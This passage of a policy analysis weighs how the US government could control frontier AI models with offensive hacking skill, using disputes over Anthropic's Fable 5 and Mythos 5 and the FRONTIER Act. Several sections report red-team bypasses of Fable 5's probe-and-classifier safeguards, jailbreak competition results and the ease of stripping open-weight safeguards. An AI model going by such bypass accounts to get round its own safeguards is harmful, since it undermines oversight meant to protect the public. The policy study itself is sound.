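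A capability threshold therefore needs a description of the harm as well as a number. Anthropic's framework has two tiers for hacking risk. In the lower tier, a model gives meaningful technical help with known methods of attack but still needs people to complete large operations. In the upper tier, it runs whole operations by itself and develops new methods. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower tier. A government that agreed with that assessment and set T at fully autonomous attacks would not have controlled Mythos 5. If it set T at meaningful technical help, it would probably have had to control many other companies' models too.

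### Which version of Fable 5 to judge

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so testing them without safeguards gives the same result. But customers used Fable 5 through a service that screened their requests. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checked all traffic and passed anything suspicious to a separate AI model, which decided whether to block it. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench, these safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 then took over, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 was no more useful to a hacker than Opus 4.8.

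The next table applies both tests to ExploitBench scores. The thresholds are only examples: T is 50 per cent, d is 10 points, and B is GPT-5.5's 34 per cent.

| What officials judge | Score | Capability test | Incremental-risk test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare model | 78% | Control | Control |
| Fable 5 with its safeguards working | About 40% | No control | No control |
| Fable 5 after the bypass Amazon reported | Not measured, but weaker models could do the same work | No control on this evidence | No control on this evidence |
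| Fable 5 if its safeguards failed completely | Up to 78% | Control | Control |

What is being judged matters more here than which test is used. Hoefer reads the dispute as one between Anthropic's incremental-risk argument and a possible capability test, but both sides may have applied an incremental-risk test to different things. The official who told Axios that other companies' models fell short of Mythos's level was making an incremental-risk argument about the bare model, while Anthropic was making one about what Amazon's bypass had produced. The R Street Institute objects that the bypass also worked on GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. That is a good objection if officials were worried about the bypass itself, but not if they saw it as a sign that the remaining safeguards might fail.

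AISI's testers needed only a few hours to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a whole one, and they were still working on it at launch. In a public competition against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, about 100,000 attempts produced two bypasses, each for a single task. The competition probably made the safeguards look somewhat stronger than they were, because competitors couldn't automate their attacks through the API, as a real attacker might. Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards.

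This evidence suggests a complete bypass was possible but would have taken experts days or longer. Anthropic also kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks and close the gaps. Officials should judge a service by what a skilled attacker could get from it with realistic effort, which for Fable 5 in June was well short of Mythos 5's full ability. If the weights will leave the developer, officials should judge the model without its filters, because the recipient can run it that way.

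A licence based on a model's safeguards would need regular review, because developers change those safeguards. For example, Anthropic lets Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, look for vulnerabilities in source code. The bypass that led to the June order got Fable 5 to do much the same thing.

### An open-weight rival

Nobody can filter requests to a model that runs on the user's own computers. CAISI warns that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong they are. Moonshot therefore tried to limit what Kimi K3.1 Pro could do in the first place, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

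| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |

The new training would have added about 57 points without the cuts, which removed fewer than 10 of them. That fits AISI's view that hacking skill comes with general progress. Someone with the weights could probably also recover some of the lost ability by training the model on the missing material.

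Kimi K3.1 Pro would fail a capability test with almost any threshold. By Moonshot's figures, it adds no risk under the incremental-risk test, because DeepSeek's model scored higher. But Moonshot chose the tasks and did the scoring, and Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check the numbers until it published the weights, which it had promised to do by 4 November. The model's 81 per cent can't be compared with Mythos 5's 78 per cent on ExploitBench, because the tests are different. Moonshot says its model is behind the best closed ones.

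In independent tests of the previous version, Kimi K3, CAISI and AISI gave it a score of 32 per cent on ExploitBench, the best for an open-weight model at that time. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that it never ran code of its choice on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the strongest models in the comparison did so on 20 on average. An average score can therefore hide that a model never finishes an attack. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found that the best closed models were better at long operations, which require recovering from setbacks and working reliably throughout.

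Open-weight models are quickly catching up with closed ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, was about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. If a four-month lag is typical, controlling a closed model gives defenders a few months to fix their software before an open model matches it. That time may be very valuable, but the short lag is a reason to give the control an expiry date.

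Neither test gives Washington much power over Kimi K3.1 Pro, because its developer, Moonshot, is Chinese, but the tests would treat its American competitors differently. Under the incremental-risk test, the model's release raises B and so exempts closed models that are no more capable. Under the capability test, American companies would still need licences to sell those closed models to foreigners, even though the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro is at least as capable.

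### Controlling the use or the user

The government could instead leave the model uncontrolled and restrict dangerous customers and purposes. ECRA already requires Commerce to consider the likely end uses and end users when it decides how strictly to control an emerging technology. Commerce must also require licences at least for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. The June letter went much further by requiring a licence for every country.

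ECRA also lets the government control some activities of Americans, whether or not they export an item. The statute lists activities relating to specific "foreign military, security, or intelligence services", as well as help with certain weapons. BIS could use this power to forbid American developers from knowingly serving a foreign intelligence agency, without proving that a model's answer is an export. Such a rule, aimed at the military-intelligence risk Lutnick cited, would have been much narrower than a worldwide ban.

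It would work reasonably well for large, openly identified customers, such as a subsidiary of a listed company. It would do little against disguised customers or criminals who have never attracted attention, and a customer's purpose is no easier to check than its identity. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that a general-purpose model has so many uses that lawmakers can't foresee all the dangerous ones, and that broad rules based on use would burden many harmless users.

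### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that build frontier models. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. A covered company might have to report regularly whether it had found major new abilities in its models and how it had tested for them. They compare this with bank regulation, since a bank's products change constantly and can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time because a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory.

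Critics of a capability trigger mainly object that researchers still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. They add that such a trigger would discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published detailed evidence of Mythos 5's hacking skill, and under a capability trigger that evidence would be the government's best reason to restrict the model, while a company that tested less would have less to report. A developer can't escape a spending threshold by not testing.

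A rule for developers would also address risks that export licences miss, such as poor security against theft. It could require better protection of the weights and checks on staff before anything was stolen. Companies might try to avoid the rule by dividing their spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one.

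The proposal has two large gaps as a substitute for export controls. It addresses the regulation of frontier AI in general, so it doesn't settle which foreigners may use a model. It also covers only developers that spend heavily. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for the largest developers would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer. This problem seems to have begun already with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose Beijing developer would be largely beyond the reach of an American statute. Regulating developers would still complement an incremental-risk test by giving officials the information they need to apply it.

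The table compares these approaches, along with the compute thresholds that the US and Chinese governments have proposed.

| Trigger for control | False alarms | Misses | What a regulator must be able to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental risk | Models whose foreign equivalents officials don't know about | Dangerous progress made in small steps | The model's ability, and the best ability available elsewhere |
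| Capability | Models no better than free ones, including those defenders rely on | Abilities that aren't on the list or that testers fail to bring out | The model's ability, against a threshold tied to a specific harm |
| Training compute | Large but harmless models | Efficient models, and those improved by distillation | The number of operations used in training |
| End use or end user | Legitimate customers with suspicious ownership or requests | Disguised customers and unknown criminals | Customers' identity, ownership and purpose |
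| Size of the developer | Large companies whose models are harmless | Dangerous models from small or foreign developers | Annual spending, and the quality of the company's testing and security |

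## Who should draw the line

Someone has to decide whether a model meets the test for control. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary made that decision in a private letter to one company. Ten days earlier, President Trump had ordered a milder, voluntary arrangement in which developers show the government their strongest models before releasing them. Critics say the threat of another letter has made this arrangement compulsory.

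### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It also required them to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model qualifies.

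This is a capability test, and it covers only hacking. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer can't run it to check its own model, as it could check a compute threshold by counting its training operations. It can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies, and officials may share their assessments "as appropriate".

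The same officials had to design a voluntary framework for covered models. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Under the text, the 30 days end when those partners get the model, so the public may wait longer, though some accounts describe the period as ending with public release. Because the delay affects Americans and foreigners alike, the scheme controls release rather than export.

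The order also states that nothing in this section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Just Security, Trump withdrew an earlier draft hours before a signing ceremony in May because he worried it might slow American companies down in the race with China.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model, that major developers can decline to take part, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that if many companies do take part, the government will hold sensitive details about all their models, which would make its systems a target for spies.

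### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The best public description is a summary of Axios reports in *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a non-profit group suing for the document. The framework reportedly covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, without clearly defining either condition. It excludes open models. During the 30-day review, which officials from several parts of the government carry out, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, restricts its own employees' access and logs any use.

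The document appears to be unclassified, but a White House official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House showed it to selected companies on 4 August. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Her argument that secrecy favours incumbents is persuasive, because a company that has read the rules can plan its releases around them, while a start-up that hasn't must guess.

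In September a coalition from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026). That month, Protect Democracy's lawsuit produced 132 pages of records, almost entirely blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved. The text was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell about it. One open question is whether a developer may share a covered model with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its launch, and nobody outside the scheme knows whether the institute could help test the next model.

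### Is the scheme voluntary?

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the company as saying that it was starting with "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request and had shared their names with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

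The framework did not exist yet, so OpenAI was following a request rather than a set procedure. On the day OpenAI's preview began, Commerce also let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The two competitors' best models were then available only to customers known to the government, Anthropic's because of a legal order and OpenAI's because the company had agreed.

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler confirmed to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications, therefore had no formal say in a worldwide requirement. Kessler left risk assessment to CAISI, but Trump's order puts the NSA in charge of judging models and gives Commerce only a consulting role.

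Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the order.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says this makes the scheme "voluntary" in name only, because a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product has good reason to agree to the next request. The centre accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to a president holding this power in secret. Officials could, for instance, give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

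The administration's main answer is the order's disclaimer. It denies only that the order itself creates a licensing power, and another clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have. The centre sees a "stark contradiction" between the disclaimer and the letter sent ten days later, but Commerce relied on ECRA, so it did not break the order. However, this defence also means that the disclaimer never protected developers from a licence requirement under other laws.

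Another article in Just Security predicted that courts would immediately block any permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. In June, the controls ended before a judge could rule. A developer with many foreign customers might win its case but still lose months of sales, so a request is hard to refuse. Although the scheme is legally voluntary, it is therefore probably close to compulsory for the largest companies. The evidence that companies have so little choice is mostly one staged release and one official's warning, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, such as its government contracts.

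### Comparing the decision-makers

The table gives a rough judgement of each possible decision-maker, based on how it has acted so far or could act under current law.

| Decision-maker | Speed | Technical knowledge | Protection against favouritism | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, by private letter | Hours | Borrowed from other agencies | Weak, since it can single out one company | Weak |
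| BIS, by published rule | Days to years | Better if outsiders can comment | Fair, since one text binds everybody | Fair, though courts have a small role |
| CAISI or a similar body | Weeks | Strong | Depends on its independence | Weak until Congress defines its duties |
| Congress | Months to years | Weak on individual models | Strong when it passes general rules | Strong |
| Courts | Days for an urgent order, otherwise months | Weak | Strong | Strong, with published reasons |
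| Developers | Immediate | Strongest on their own models | Weak | Weak |
| Governments acting together | Years | Varies | Fairly strong, since many must agree | Weak, since they negotiate in private |

### BIS, by letter or by rule

A private letter suits a real emergency, such as when BIS learns that a hostile army is about to receive a controlled milling machine and there is no time to draft a general rule. The June letter did far more than stop one shipment, and BIS wrote it without consulting anyone it would affect. A short consultation with the company might have led Commerce to grant the Mythos 5 exemption for foreign staff on the first day instead of two weeks later, which would have eased Rozenshtein's worry about shutting out researchers.

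Letters also make it hard to show that the government treats competitors alike. The R Street Institute complained that Amazon's bypass also worked on GPT-5.5. Commerce may have had a good answer, but it never had to give one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system" and noted that outsiders could not tell whether the government was acting on safety concerns or attacking Anthropic, with which it already had a quarrel. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, criticized the government for increasingly making major policy through private letters.

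Publishing a rule would fix part of this with little delay. A temporary entry like the one BIS used for image-analysis software in 2020 can take effect the day it appears. An entry like this covering models with a described hacking ability would have bound OpenAI and Anthropic equally, and outsiders could have pointed out its mistakes. The Harvard Law Review agrees that Commerce could in principle have put the models on the control list, but considers this unlikely after the government abandoned its earlier entry for weights. A list entry would also not settle whether an answer to a prompt is an export.

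Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on model releases. But when Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies instead of paying for more enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The agency was asking to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. More investigators would help it catch smugglers, but not decide which models are dangerous.

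### ECRA's procedure for new technologies

Congress has already written a procedure for deciding which emerging technologies to control, and Lutnick cited it in June. It works roughly as follows:

- The President runs a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify technologies essential to national security.
- The agencies draw on public and classified information, reviews of foreign investment, and advice from committees that include outside experts.
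- The public gets a chance to comment.
- Commerce sets controls on what the agencies have identified, either by regulation or, as an interim measure, by telling a person that a licence is required.
- The State Department proposes the control to the relevant international group. If the group has not adopted it after three years, officials must decide whether national security justifies keeping an American control alone.

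This division of labour is good on paper, because several departments have a say, outsiders can object, and Commerce can still move quickly once the agencies have identified a technology. But officials have struggled to define "emerging technology". In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on 14 broad categories, one of which was AI and machine learning.

Fable 5 was too new in June to have gone through the interagency process, so Lutnick would have had to rely on a broad earlier category such as AI. On that reading, almost any software company could receive such a letter, and the process would not constrain anyone.

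### What courts can do

Courts normally keep agencies within such limits. But ECRA exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual review, so the department may never have to show a judge that it had evidence, explained its decision and considered the obvious alternatives. That leaves a company to argue that officials acted outside the statute altogether. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

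A company might have a better chance in court here. If answering a prompt is not an export, Commerce fairly plainly exceeded its power. Judges also sometimes require clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic importance, although some doubt that this rule applies to national security. The company could bring constitutional claims too, and a judge had already found that the record supporting the government's declaration of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was thin.

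Courts should be able to ask for the evidence behind an order. Judges can't choose the threshold for a dangerous model, but they can check whether officials followed one that somebody else has set. The argument for keeping judges out is that they know little about exploits, may not see the secret evidence in time and cannot undo the harm if they lift the order on a dangerous model. That is a sensible reason to let an order stay in force while a court considers it.

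### Technical bodies and developers

CAISI knows more about testing models than any other part of the Commerce Department. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI models to test before release since 2024 and that other leading laboratories joined them this year. The institute endorses a suggestion that developers show CAISI materially new capabilities a few weeks before launch, which would need no new law. It opposes anything stronger, arguing that a "regulatory choke point" would become a political tool of whichever administration inherits it.

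The events of June support the institute's fear, but they also show the limits of its remedy. According to Anthropic, CAISI found Fable 5's safeguards extremely strong, but nothing obliged the Secretary to follow that finding, publish it or explain why he disagreed. A technical body that can only advise does little to protect a developer that has passed its tests, or the public when a developer refuses to be tested. A company might also abandon an informal bargain as soon as it became inconvenient.

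The NSA knows a great deal about hacking but has a conflict of interest. It protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and early access to a model that finds unknown flaws helps it do both. In the 1990s, its recommendation to license encryption also served its need to read other people's messages. This conflict doesn't make its benchmark wrong, but someone outside the agency should be able to check the results.

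Developers can act faster than any government. Anthropic held back its first Mythos model in April and chose the early users itself, without a government order. It also knew its safeguards better than the officials who judged them. But a developer profits from release, and it decides which banks and software companies can find their flaws before their rivals do. Even an honest developer has trouble proving that it chose fairly. Commercial interests also overlap. In June, Amazon was Anthropic's investor, reseller and critic at once.

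### Other governments

A control shared by several countries is harder to evade or abuse. It would also address the resentment of allies, who lost access in June because of a decision made in Washington. But the usual forum is the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia can block decisions and China, which makes the strongest open models, isn't a member. Wassenaar is also far too slow to keep up with AI models, as the eight-year history of the intrusion-software controls suggests.

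Smaller groups of countries can move faster. In September 2024 BIS restricted quantum computers and some chip-making equipment alongside like-minded governments, and waived the licence requirement for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. A similar arrangement could cover model weights, because a government can describe them and a company can keep track of copies. Governments would find it harder to agree on access to a running model, since few countries besides the United States have frontier models to withhold and many want to use them. Testing models together will probably be easier than sharing veto power. CAISI and its British counterpart both tested Kimi K3 without having to agree on how to respond to the results.

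### Congress

Most people in the dispute want Congress to settle it, including Anthropic, the company that received the letter. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. According to S&P Global, it wanted a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress supports a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to courts and perhaps a congressional veto. The R Street Institute objects that if export controls can't work without physical chokepoints, they are the wrong tool no matter who administers them.

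Congress cannot judge each new model, but it can decide who does and on what grounds. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would mainly hand the choice back to the Commerce Secretary. Other bills divide the work differently:

- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory testing in the Energy Department before release for models above a compute threshold, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes.
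- A draft bill from June 2026, summarised in a document from U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, $100 million a year for three years, and power to pay technical experts above normal government rates.
- A House "kill switch" bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports that it followed a hacking incident involving an OpenAI model.

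The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill went to two committees, and the September record shows no further action. In September, Trahan, a Democratic sponsor, helped lead a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately on AI.

### Who would do what under the FRONTIER Act

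The bill is not an export law. It would regulate developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those that earn and spend more. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the roles:

- A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, after public comment, and license private organisations to assess developers.
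- The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire one of these organisations. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
- The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that poses such a risk.
- The federal trial court in Washington would hear challenges.
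- Congress would receive a copy of each emergency order, within three days under the bill's text.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with certain weapons, acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes control. For weapons, including cyber weapons, only help that is "not publicly available" counts, so the bill contains something like an incremental-risk test. It also excludes information that people can find elsewhere, unless the only other source is another large AI model. Anthropic therefore could not have used this exclusion by arguing that rival models could write the same exploit.

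The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order. If the danger was too urgent for that, he would have to explain why in writing. The order would have to describe the risk and the conditions for lifting the order. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. The Secretary would bear the burden of proof. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with secrets redacted.

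Under these rules, Lutnick would have had to explain in June how a few reportedly minor flaws could lead to a catastrophe, and Anthropic would have known from the start what it had to do. But no court would have reviewed the order, because judges could not hear a challenge to a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except for a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A provisional order issued on 12 June could have run until 27 July, while the actual controls lasted only until 30 June.

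The bill would also leave the final decision with the same political appointee, the Secretary, who would have to consult the new Under Secretary but could overrule that official. The Secretary would need a technical assessment before making a formal finding, but only if he had already published methods for one, so he could avoid the requirement by not publishing any. An amendment requiring CAISI to publish methods and the Secretary to respond to CAISI's findings would prevent this without delaying a provisional order.

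The bill also has the usual weakness of compute thresholds, and makes it worse by letting the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it.

The clause most relevant to export controls would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an action that bypassed the procedure. But whether the clause applies depends on the government's reasons for acting. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of foreign military-intelligence use and made no finding of imminent catastrophe. A future Secretary could send another letter under ECRA on the same ground and argue that the FRONTIER Act did not apply. A judge might consider reasons beyond the stated one, since the clause covers actions based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk. Congress could avoid the argument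 by also stating when, if ever, Commerce may use an export letter to stop a developer from serving its customers.
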